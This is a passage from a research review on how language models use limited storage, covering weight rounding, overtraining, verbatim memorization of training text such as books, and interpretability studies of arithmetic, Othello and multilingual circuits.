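Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained 160-million-parameter models on about 12 billion to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run. Rounding did similar damage to all of them, from the shortest run, with about 75 tokens per parameter, to the longest, with about 625. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with this kind of schedule, the damage stayed level for the 160-million-parameter model and still grew for a 70-million-parameter one, but more slowly than under the original schedule.

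The number of training tokens may affect how well a model tolerates rounding of its weights, but the learning rate has a much larger effect. This is probably because small updates let training settle in a narrow valley of the loss, where a slight change to the weights raises the loss sharply. Two other results are also evidence against the idea that this tolerance measures how much of a model's capacity is used. Further training on long documents made SmolLM3 more tolerant of rounding, and averaging the weights of several OLMo 2 models produced a model more tolerant than any of them.

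Comparisons between model sizes are also inconclusive. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that reducing precision from 8 bits to 4 lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score only from 73.08% to 72.67%, but lowered Qwen2.5-0.5B's from 21.31% to 12.77%. A model that small could be fragile for reasons other than overtraining. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports the opposite pattern after rounding only the attention heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. In both the Pythia and OPT families, a larger share of the damage reached the output in larger models, rising in OPT from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion.

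### Training on something new

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's pretraining to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on three trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards it was worse, by up to 3% on a test of following instructions and about 2% on science questions, and performed at roughly the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

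OLMo-7B showed no such reversal, although it also trained on up to three trillion tokens. It saw only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so the difference is consistent with the smaller model running short of storage capacity.

In a more controlled experiment, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to models that had trained for longer. Longer training also made the models better before the noise was added, so their performance with noise first improved with more pretraining and then got worse. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

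In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) considered whether limited capacity could explain this forgetting, because a model at capacity would have to lose some old knowledge to store new knowledge. They fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each and found that the models forgot more at high learning rates than at low ones, even when they had learned the new data equally well. If limited capacity were the only cause, the models should have forgotten about the same amount at both rates.

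Rofin and colleagues instead blame the falling learning rate in pretraining, which makes the loss more sensitive to changes in the weights. In Springer and colleagues' controlled experiment, models trained for longer were more fragile even though every model finished with a learning rate of zero, which is a difficulty for this explanation. However, the learning rate fell gradually over each run, so the longer runs also spent more steps at low rates. The two accounts are compatible, and a shortage of model capacity could add to the forgetting.

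### Extending a property to related things

People who hear that robins have a certain bone expect sparrows to have it too, but are less sure about whales. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova et al., 2026) tested whether language models generalize the same way.

The researchers invented eight entities with made-up names and arranged them in a family tree, with two entities in each of the smallest groups. Entities that were closer in the tree had more properties in common, but the text never mentioned the groups. The researchers mixed sentences about the entities into the ordinary pretraining text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models. These sentences made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens.

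One extra property appeared with only one member of a pair. The researchers then measured the probability that the model gave to this property for the other member, and compared it with the probability for properties of more distant entities:

induction advantage = log *p*(property of the sibling) − average log *p*(properties of distant entities)

The models extended the property mainly to the sibling. This preference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the text, leaving no evidence of the groups.

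With the same data, larger models generalized less. The advantage fell from the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) to the largest (2.8 billion), and from the one-billion to the seven-billion OLMo 2 model. The larger Pythia models memorized the stated facts faster but extended properties along the tree more slowly. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that representing the groups is easier for a small model because it can't store every pair of entity and property quickly enough.

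This is some of the best evidence for the capacity argument in real language models, because only the size of the model changed. But the facts amount to fewer than a hundred pairs, which would fill a tiny fraction of even the smallest model's capacity, and the models trained on them thousands of times. The result therefore seems to depend more on how fast a model memorizes than on how much it can hold, as in the race between memorizing and learning a rule in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*.

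Longer pretraining had the opposite effect from increasing model size. When Sobotka and colleagues introduced the entities at later checkpoints of the same model, the model generally extended properties along the tree more strongly. This would follow from the capacity argument if longer training leaves less free capacity. But a model trained for longer has also learned more about how language describes groups of things, which could help it generalize regardless of its free capacity.

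The researchers also examined the models' internal states for each entity. In the OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters, entities from the same group had similar states, and a clustering program could reconstruct the entire tree from them. A property learned for one entity may therefore spread to its sibling because the model represents the two similarly. This form of sharing doesn't require a general procedure that the model could apply to unrelated tasks.

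## What trained models recall word for word

A model that can correctly output a rare fact may or may not have memorized the text it learned the fact from. Researchers test this by prompting the model with the opening of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues the passage word for word.

### Two ways to test recall

In the usual setup, the model is given the 50-token opening of a training passage and generates the next 50 tokens, picking the most probable token at every step. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that most researchers count the passage as recalled only if all 50 generated tokens match the original.

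This makes the test brittle. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reran it on strings from a published list of text that the Pythia models had memorized. About 10% to 20% of the strings failed, probably because small numerical differences between hardware and software setups changed a few tokens.

The other test computes how likely the model is to produce the continuation. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, multiplied the probabilities of the correct tokens:

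*p* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*₅₀

Here *q*ₜ is the probability the model gives to the *t*-th token of the true continuation after all the correct tokens before it. Even if every token has a probability of 90%, *p* is only about 0.5%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues counted a passage as recalled if *p* was at least 0.1%, which requires about 87% per token. This threshold corresponds to a code length of at most 10 bits for the 50 tokens, or 0.2 bits per token. The original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA needed about 2.8 bits per token for ordinary web text.

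A model can fail this test too, even when it has memorized the text. Llama 3.1 70B recalled about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when prompted with 50-token openings and nearly 80% with 800-token openings.

### Text that a model can produce without having stored it

A model that has learned to count in Roman numerals can continue a list of them whether or not that list was in its training data. A recall test therefore needs a comparison with similar text that the model can't have seen.

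Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training cutoff. With 10-token continuations, the model completed 7.54% of the passages it had seen and about 1.84% of the others, so ordinary prediction could account for about a quarter of the apparent recall. With 50-token continuations, it completed 0.74% of the seen passages and one supposedly unseen passage, whose text turned out to be in the training data.

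Another way to check is to delete the text and train again. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models on 33.6 billion tokens and collected document openings that each model could complete exactly. They then removed every exact copy of these openings from the corpus and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to about 40% of the deleted texts.

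Near-copies explain most of this. When Liu and colleagues removed every passage that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target, the share fell to about 1%, and more of what remained followed simple patterns, such as counting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the first experiment and found that many of the texts the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate.

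The two explanations differ in what the model has to store. A model that completes a licence because it has seen a hundred variants has stored the licence, whereas one that continues a numbered list needs only the rule for counting. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) puts predictable text such as numbered lists in a separate category, reconstruction.

Comparing a book with unseen text can also reveal stored text that a model would almost never produce. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author, published after Llama 3.1's training cutoff. After they removed quotations of older text from the later book, Llama 3.1 70B gave none of its remaining 50-token passages a probability above about 10⁻²¹, while passages above that level covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. At a thousand attempts per second, producing a passage with a probability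 of 10⁻²¹ would take longer than the age of the universe. The model was likely to produce only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* within 100,000 attempts per passage.

### Recall by model size and family

Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, tested 20 models from six families whose training data are public. They sampled 300,000 sequences from each type of text in a family's corpus, such as code or Wikipedia, and used openings and continuations of 32 tokens. Their counts give roughly these rates of exact recall:

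| Family | Parameters | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million to 12 billion | 0.04% | 0.21% |
| OLMo 1 | 1 to 7 billion | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| OLMo 3 | 7 to 32 billion | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| StarCoder | 1 to 7 billion | 6.8% | 8.3% |

Within each family, recall rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, much more slowly than storage capacity, which grows in proportion to size. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model recalled only about 27% more sequences than the one-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. If storage were the main limit on exact recall, the difference should have been far larger. A likelier limit is the amount of text that repeats often enough for a model to memorize it.

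Recall differs more between model families than between sizes, in large part because the families trained on different data. StarCoder trained only on code, which is full of repeated headers and standard fragments. The largest Pythia model recalled 2.8% of the sequences from GitHub but only about one in 7,500 from Wikipedia. The rates also weight every type of text equally, regardless of its share of the corpus, and are not compared with rates for unseen text. Some of StarCoder's 8.3% is probably code that any good model of code could predict.

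Chen and colleagues also scored each continuation by the share of its 32 tokens that matched the original, position by position. Most scores were low, but a sharp spike appeared at 100%, with few scores in between. The scoring exaggerates this split, because a single extra word shifts everything after it and can give a nearly perfect continuation a low score.

### A few books almost whole

Average rates can hide large differences between texts. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book about ten characters at a time, then measured how much of the book was in continuations the model could recall.

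Llama 3.1 70B recalled about 0.6% of random sequences from Books3. It recalled less than 2% of the text of most of the 200 books tested, but about 49% of *The Alchemist*, 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and effectively all of *1984*.

The next table uses a stricter threshold, a probability of at least 1%, for three models trained on Books3. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of Books3.

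| Model | *Harry Potter* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The two Llama models are about the same size, but Llama 3.1 trained on roughly ten times as much text as Llama 1 and so had about a tenth of the storage per token. It still recalled far more of *Harry Potter*. Its larger corpus presumably contained more copies of the book and more quotations from it, though Meta has not released the training data needed to check this.

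As a control, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 was trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, they found no passage close to the threshold.

Llama 3.1 70B also reproduced *Harry Potter* almost perfectly in one continuous run, starting from only the first few characters of the book, "Mr. and Mrs. D". The run used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at once and looks for the most probable one. Each new stretch of output became part of the next prompt. The only other text supplied was a chapter heading whenever generation stopped at the end of a chapter. The output had a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1 against the 304-page original.

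### How many times a model has to see a text

Nobody outside Meta knows how often *Harry Potter* appears in Llama's corpus, so the best evidence on how repetition affects recall comes from controlled training runs. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained three-billion-parameter models for one epoch on about 103 billion tokens. The corpus was mostly web text but included excerpts from old books, each repeated between one and 128 times. The models recalled almost nothing from excerpts with few copies, but recall rose with the number of copies. A model can therefore memorize text in a single epoch if the corpus contains enough copies of it.

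In a second version, each copy of an excerpt had a different section moved to the end, so that the model learned to fill gaps. This model recalled about a third fewer passages exactly across all the excerpts. Varying the form of a text seems to make exact recall harder, although varying the wording of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies made the facts in them easier to use.

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, looked for text that a model had memorized after seeing it once. Of the sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could recall, 94% appeared at least once in every five million training examples, or about 30 times over the whole run. Most of the remaining 6% were filled-in templates, slight variants of more common texts, or simple patterns.

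Huang and colleagues also inserted new passages into Pythia's training data, each only once. Even with batches much smaller than those used in pretraining, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced at most about 12 consecutive tokens. When they shuffled the passage's tokens, it reproduced about five. Karpathy's remark that a model can recite a random string after an iteration or two doesn't seem to hold for models of this size in ordinary pretraining.

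### Texts that seem forgotten

A model that fails a recall test at one point in training may pass it later without being trained on the text again. In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) tracked sequences that apparently appeared only once in the training data of Pythia-1B and another open model, Amber-7B. To exclude simple patterns, they chose sequences that a standard compression program could barely shorten. They counted the edits needed to turn the model's 64-token continuation into the true one.

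Most of these sequences were never memorized. For the rest, the number of edits fluctuated between checkpoints but showed no upward trend, which steady forgetting would have produced. Some sequences that needed more than 50 edits at one checkpoint needed fewer than 10 within the next 10,000 training steps.

Duan and colleagues suspected that the model had stored these texts all along, and that later training acted on them like random noise. To test this, they added a small random number to every weight of the earlier checkpoint, repeated this 200 times, and kept the best continuation. This recovered many of the hidden texts, but not texts outside the training data. Sampling 200 continuations from the unchanged model did not recover the hidden texts. Those texts had an unusually low loss, so a text's probability can show that the model memorized it even when the model does not output it.

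The evidence that one exposure created these memories is weaker. Duan and colleagues searched for repeats by matching runs of at least 30 tokens, so they could have missed slightly altered copies. Two of their published examples are an automatic reply from an Ubuntu chat channel and a website disclaimer, both kinds of text that exist in many versions. Liu and colleagues' retraining experiment shows that exposure to such versions can be enough to create a memory of this kind.

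*Don't Forget!* offers a possible reason why some rare strings last. In simulated updates to Pythia models, training on other text tended to undo the memorization of strings that appeared more than five times in the corpus, so the model needed further copies to restore them. It had little effect on memorized strings that appeared five times or fewer. The comparison used only 32 strings of each kind. Some of the rare strings may also have lasted because they were partly predictable, in which case ordinary training would help maintain them.

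### How whole books fit into so little storage

At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 70B can store about 252 billion bits. Spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.017 bits per token. *Harry Potter* has roughly 100,000 tokens, so its share would be about 1,700 bits, enough to store about two pages at 2.8 bits per token.

Storing the whole book would take about 280,000 bits, which is more than 160 times its even share but only about a millionth of the model's capacity. The even share assumes that the book appears once in the corpus. If the corpus contains the equivalent of 170 copies, counting quotations, their combined share would be enough to store the whole book, because the model needs to store the text only once. The model evidently uses its storage very unevenly, mostly for repeated text.

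The model recalls little of most other books partly because a passage from an obscure novel rarely reappears in new text, and a few exposures are seldom enough to fix it in the weights. Limited capacity alone doesn't explain the poor recall. If every book in Books3 were as long as *Harry Potter*, storing them all would take about 56 billion bits, a little over a fifth of the model's capacity, though this would leave less room for other knowledge.

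These results show that a model can memorize some of its training text even if it trains on the corpus only once. They are still consistent with the claim that a model's weights don't have room to store most of that text.

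## What circuits inside trained models show about sharing

If limited storage pushed language models toward compact algorithms, researchers who study the internals of trained models should find such algorithms there. Addition is a good test case because, as the numbers get longer, a table of all the answers soon becomes too large for any network to store.

### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers usually find the neurons and attention heads that make up a circuit by activation patching. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave language models a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and a second such as "21 + 17 =". They then ran the first problem again, but replaced one component's output with its output from the second problem. If this makes 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component matters to the answer.

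To check that they had found the whole circuit, they replaced every component outside it with its average output over many problems:

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the full model − score with nothing)

The score measures how strongly the model favours the right answer, relative to a baseline in which every component gives its average output. The circuits averaged 0.96 across the four basic operations, so they accounted for nearly all of the models' performance.

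Researchers also use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's internal state, whether or not the network uses that property.

### Narrow rules and a helix

Nikankin and colleagues studied how four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters do arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers to the end of the prompt. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produce the answer there. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, are enough to produce the answer.

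Most of these neurons follow narrow rules. For example, one responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and makes the numbers in that range more likely, while others respond when the first number is even. Each rule raises the right answer's score a little, and several together make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this set of rules a "bag of heuristics". On the problems a rule applied to, switching off all its neurons lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points.

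Pythia-6.9B first became good at arithmetic about a sixth of the way through training, and these rules were already the main source of its accuracy then. They continued to build up gradually, and no general procedure had replaced them by the end of training.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly picture in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models represent a number *a* mainly through these values:

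*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

For each period *T*, the cosine and sine place the number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. On the circle with a period of 10, 36 and 6 are at the same point. The first value, *a* itself, stretches the circles into a helix.

Adding then works like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle of 10, adding 59 to 36 means starting at 6 and moving nine steps forward to 5, the last digit of 95. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the end of the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

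To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's full internal state for one number with a version rebuilt from these nine values. The rebuilt version restored the right answer's score about 86% as well as the full state did. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines two helices into a third, and they say the models may use several methods at once.

### How both descriptions can be right

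A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 5 follows a narrow rule, but it also responds to one point on the circle with period 10. Similarly, rules about even numbers correspond to the circle with period 2, and rules about ranges correspond to the circle with period 100 or to the straight line.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connected the two descriptions in Llama 3.1 8B. They found that addition relies heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's feed-forward neurons. Switching them off cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer cut it only to 86%.

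The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each period. Within a group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on that period's circle. Two neurons handle period 2, and without them the model gave more probability to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. A group of neurons therefore computes the sum for one period, even though each neuron looks like a heuristic on its own.

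This removes much of the apparent conflict, at least for one model and fairly small numbers. Whether the result counts as an algorithm depends partly on the definition. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate groups of neurons for different digit positions and treats them as evidence of a structured process that goes beyond heuristics.

Things other than storage also affect which method a network learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in networks trained only on addition, how the tokenizer splits numbers determines whether the circles appear. When each number is a single token, networks can learn several methods, and the optimizer affects which they learn.

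### One adder for many tasks

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses part of its arithmetic circuitry in contexts far removed from sums. They traced how the model reached an answer using a replacement model, which imitates the original with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then checked the result by intervening in the original model.

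For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another has a lookup feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which indicates that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

The same lookup feature was active in a table of astronomical observations. One observation began at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the model's answer changed to 1998.

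This is strong evidence of a shared subroutine, because changing one piece of the computation changed the answer to a question that doesn't look like arithmetic. But the shared piece is an entry in a small table of digit pairs, so a model can reuse a computation widely even when that computation isn't a compact procedure.

Feucht and colleagues found similar sharing in questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked for the month six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's state from this question into its processing of an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Nearly all the neurons that mattered for the calendar questions were among the 28 used for addition.

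Saving storage can hardly explain why the model shares its adder here. A separate table for moving up to 12 months forward from any month would have 144 entries and take about 520 bits, while a model with eight billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. Sums are more common in text than questions about months, so training can probably connect months to an existing adder more easily than it can build a separate table. The shared route also has a weakness. When the model got a month question wrong, it had often computed the right sum but failed to convert it to a month.

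Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared arithmetic problems written as symbols, Python code and word problems in three Llama models of about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In each model, a small set of neurons served all three formats. When the 8-billion-parameter model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. That figure is partly due to the neurons' position in the later layers, where the model produces its answer, so copying their activity may simply copy the answer. The three models showed the same broad pattern, with no obvious sign that the smallest shared more neurons across formats.

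### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own and flips them. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from 20 million random games. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

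To test whether the network had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained a second one on 20 million games, leaving out every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%. They also trained probes to read the board from the network's internal state. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong, but more flexible probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. When they edited the state so that the probe reported a different disc on one square, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board.

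Later researchers found that the network tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Linear probes that label discs this way read the board with about 99.5% accuracy.

In 2024, other researchers, whose work Nikankin and colleagues cite, found that the network computes the board and the legal moves with many local rules, although its representation of the board looks like the compact model of the world that Sutskever's argument predicts. Single neurons in three of the layers almost perfectly detected about three-quarters of the 1,036 patterns of discs that make a particular move legal. Other neurons tracked how many moves had passed, which helps because corner moves are rarely legal early on. The researchers found no sign that the network also contained a shorter general algorithm, but they could not rule it out.

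*From States to Dynamics* (2026) gives the network's size as 25.3 million parameters, enough to store about 91 million bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. If a typical position has eight legal moves, each random move carries three bits, and the 20 million training games contain about 3.6 billion bits. On that estimate, the network could store only about a fortieth of its training data, so it was short of capacity if it had to memorize the games.

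Even at 100 bits for each of the 1,036 patterns, the rules would fill only about a thousandth of the network. Othello-GPT was far too small to memorize its games but could easily store local rules. This fits Mitchell's view that a large enough network can rely on many specific rules instead of an abstract model.

Depth may have been a tighter limit. The obvious way to track the board is to update it after each move, which takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. It also has to check every square at once. Turning a short program for checking moves into a parallel circuit would produce a separate copy of the same check for each square, so the circuit might also look like a collection of local rules.

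*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) studies a one-layer transformer trained to determine whether two points in a graph are connected. The network could learn a general method when connected points in the training graphs were at most three steps apart, the limit of what one layer can handle. When the training data also included graphs with connected points four steps apart, the network relied more on a heuristic, which made its solution less general.

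### What smaller Othello networks could test

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even from a one-layer Othello network. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the board representation is stronger in deeper networks. But a probe doesn't show whether a smaller network computes the board with fewer, more general rules.

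A direct test would be to train networks of several sizes on the same games and examine their circuits. If scarce storage leads to sharing, neurons in smaller networks should handle the same pattern in several parts of the board. If it leads to selective forgetting, smaller networks should start making mistakes on rare patterns. If smaller networks only pack their rules more densely, each neuron should take part in more unrelated rules.

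Shrinking the network to limit its storage would also make it narrower. At 100 bits per pattern, storage would become tight at about 29,000 parameters. An eight-layer network of that size would be only about 16 values wide, compared with 512 in the original, and would struggle to keep track of 64 squares.

Adding more rules to a network of fixed size would avoid this problem. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes networks with Othello-GPT's width and depth trained on two versions of the game at once, with 20 million games from each. With many more versions, the rules would eventually use up the network's capacity, and researchers could check whether it used the same neurons for rules the games share. But the networks in *MetaOthello* trained for 250 epochs, so the results would be hard to apply to single-epoch pretraining.

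### Features common to several languages

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly uses shared knowledge to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and then translates the result, rather than learning the answer separately in each language. It uses shared features for smallness and for the task of finding an opposite, along with separate features that keep track of the language.

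They tested this by replacing the features for finding an opposite with features for finding a synonym, taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in the language of each of the three prompts, although the new features had to be about six times as active as usual. English still had a special role, because the shared features were more strongly connected to English words than to words in the other languages.

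Lindsey and colleagues also compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. The overlap was highest in the middle layers and greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. If scarce storage were the main reason for sharing, the smaller model should have shared more. But the comparison covers only two models, which may also have differed in their training.

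By contrast, *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022) examined 43 languages in three earlier models and found less overlap between the neurons used for different languages in larger models. But it counted individual neurons, and a larger network can spread the same feature over different neurons. The overlap was greater for languages with more training data, which suggests that a model needs enough data in a language to connect it to the others.

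*Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024) followed BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, at three sizes. The overlap between languages tended to grow during training, as it might if the models were running out of capacity. But it also dropped sharply at times, especially in the smaller models, which should have been under the most pressure to share.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared how models make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages. The circuits for two languages were more alike when both languages change the verb to match the subject, as English does in "she walks", than when only one does. This suggests that models share a computation between languages that need the same one.

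Similar circuits can also develop without any pressure to share. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which two models, each trained on a different language, developed overlapping circuits for the same grammatical task. The models had no parameters in common, so the similarity saved no storage. It probably arose because the task and the network design led both models to the same solution. A multilingual model does save storage when it uses one set of neurons for both languages, but that may not be why it learned to do so.

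### Facts stored twice

A model can complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital. Lindsey and colleagues found both this two-step process and a more direct association between Dallas and Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model output "Sacramento".

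An ordinary transformer may have to store a fact more than once to use it at either step of a two-step inference, while a looped model can avoid this duplication. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) found direct evidence of the duplication in small transformers, which kept copies of some facts in both the lower and upper layers.

Storing every fact twice still takes fewer bits than memorizing every two-step answer. Suppose a network stores ten facts about each of 10,000 people, such as their teacher or their boss, and every answer is another of these people. Each fact takes about 13.3 bits, so the 100,000 facts take 1.3 million bits, and two copies take 2.7 million. There are a million two-step questions, and storing their answers along with one copy of the facts would take about 14.6 million bits.

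But the networks copied a fact to the upper layers only if it had served as a second step during training, so they could recall other facts in isolation but couldn't use them in the second step of a new question. Sharing weights between layers made the networks better at such questions. An ordinary transformer doesn't share weights between layers, so it can't avoid storing the second copy, however little storage it has.

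*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) used storage capacity to test this account. A network that needs two copies of each fact should run out of room sooner. When small transformers answered two-step questions directly, the amount of information they stored fitted the two-copy hypothesis better than the alternatives. When they wrote out the intermediate step, they stored more than the two-copy limit and came closer to the limit for one copy. This makes sense because writing the intermediate answer lets the network run all its layers again. The paper calls the result far from conclusive, partly because it covered a narrow range of sizes.

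Sharing weights between layers may not completely solve the problem. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that in networks with shared weights, grokking links memorized facts to an existing reasoning path, and that the resulting circuit may not work as well as expected with new facts.

### What the tools can miss

The methods for finding circuits may favour certain kinds of answers. Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons into categories chosen by eye, and warn that these reflect human ideas about arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether a helix fitted the data, so they could have missed other kinds of structure. A replacement model represents each step with a few active features, which suits lookup tables better than computations spread evenly over thousands of neurons.

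Lindsey and colleagues also chose their examples from the cases where their method worked, and it gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method can't show why attention heads attend to particular tokens, although that selection was an important step in the circuit for finding opposites. If general algorithms tend to work through attention, a method like this would miss part of them.

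According to *Position* (2026), most circuit research examines a single model, often at a single point in its training. Comparing models from different families doesn't isolate the effect of capacity either. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) studied three circuits in six models and found that attention type predicted a circuit's shape more reliably than parameter count did.

The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison because the different sizes trained on the same data. Researchers could repeat Feucht and colleagues' experiment at each size. If scarce storage leads to sharing, the smaller models should be more likely to use their ordinary adder for months and weekdays. The smallest models may not add well enough for the test to work, since even Pythia-6.9B correctly answered only 77% of sums of numbers below 100.
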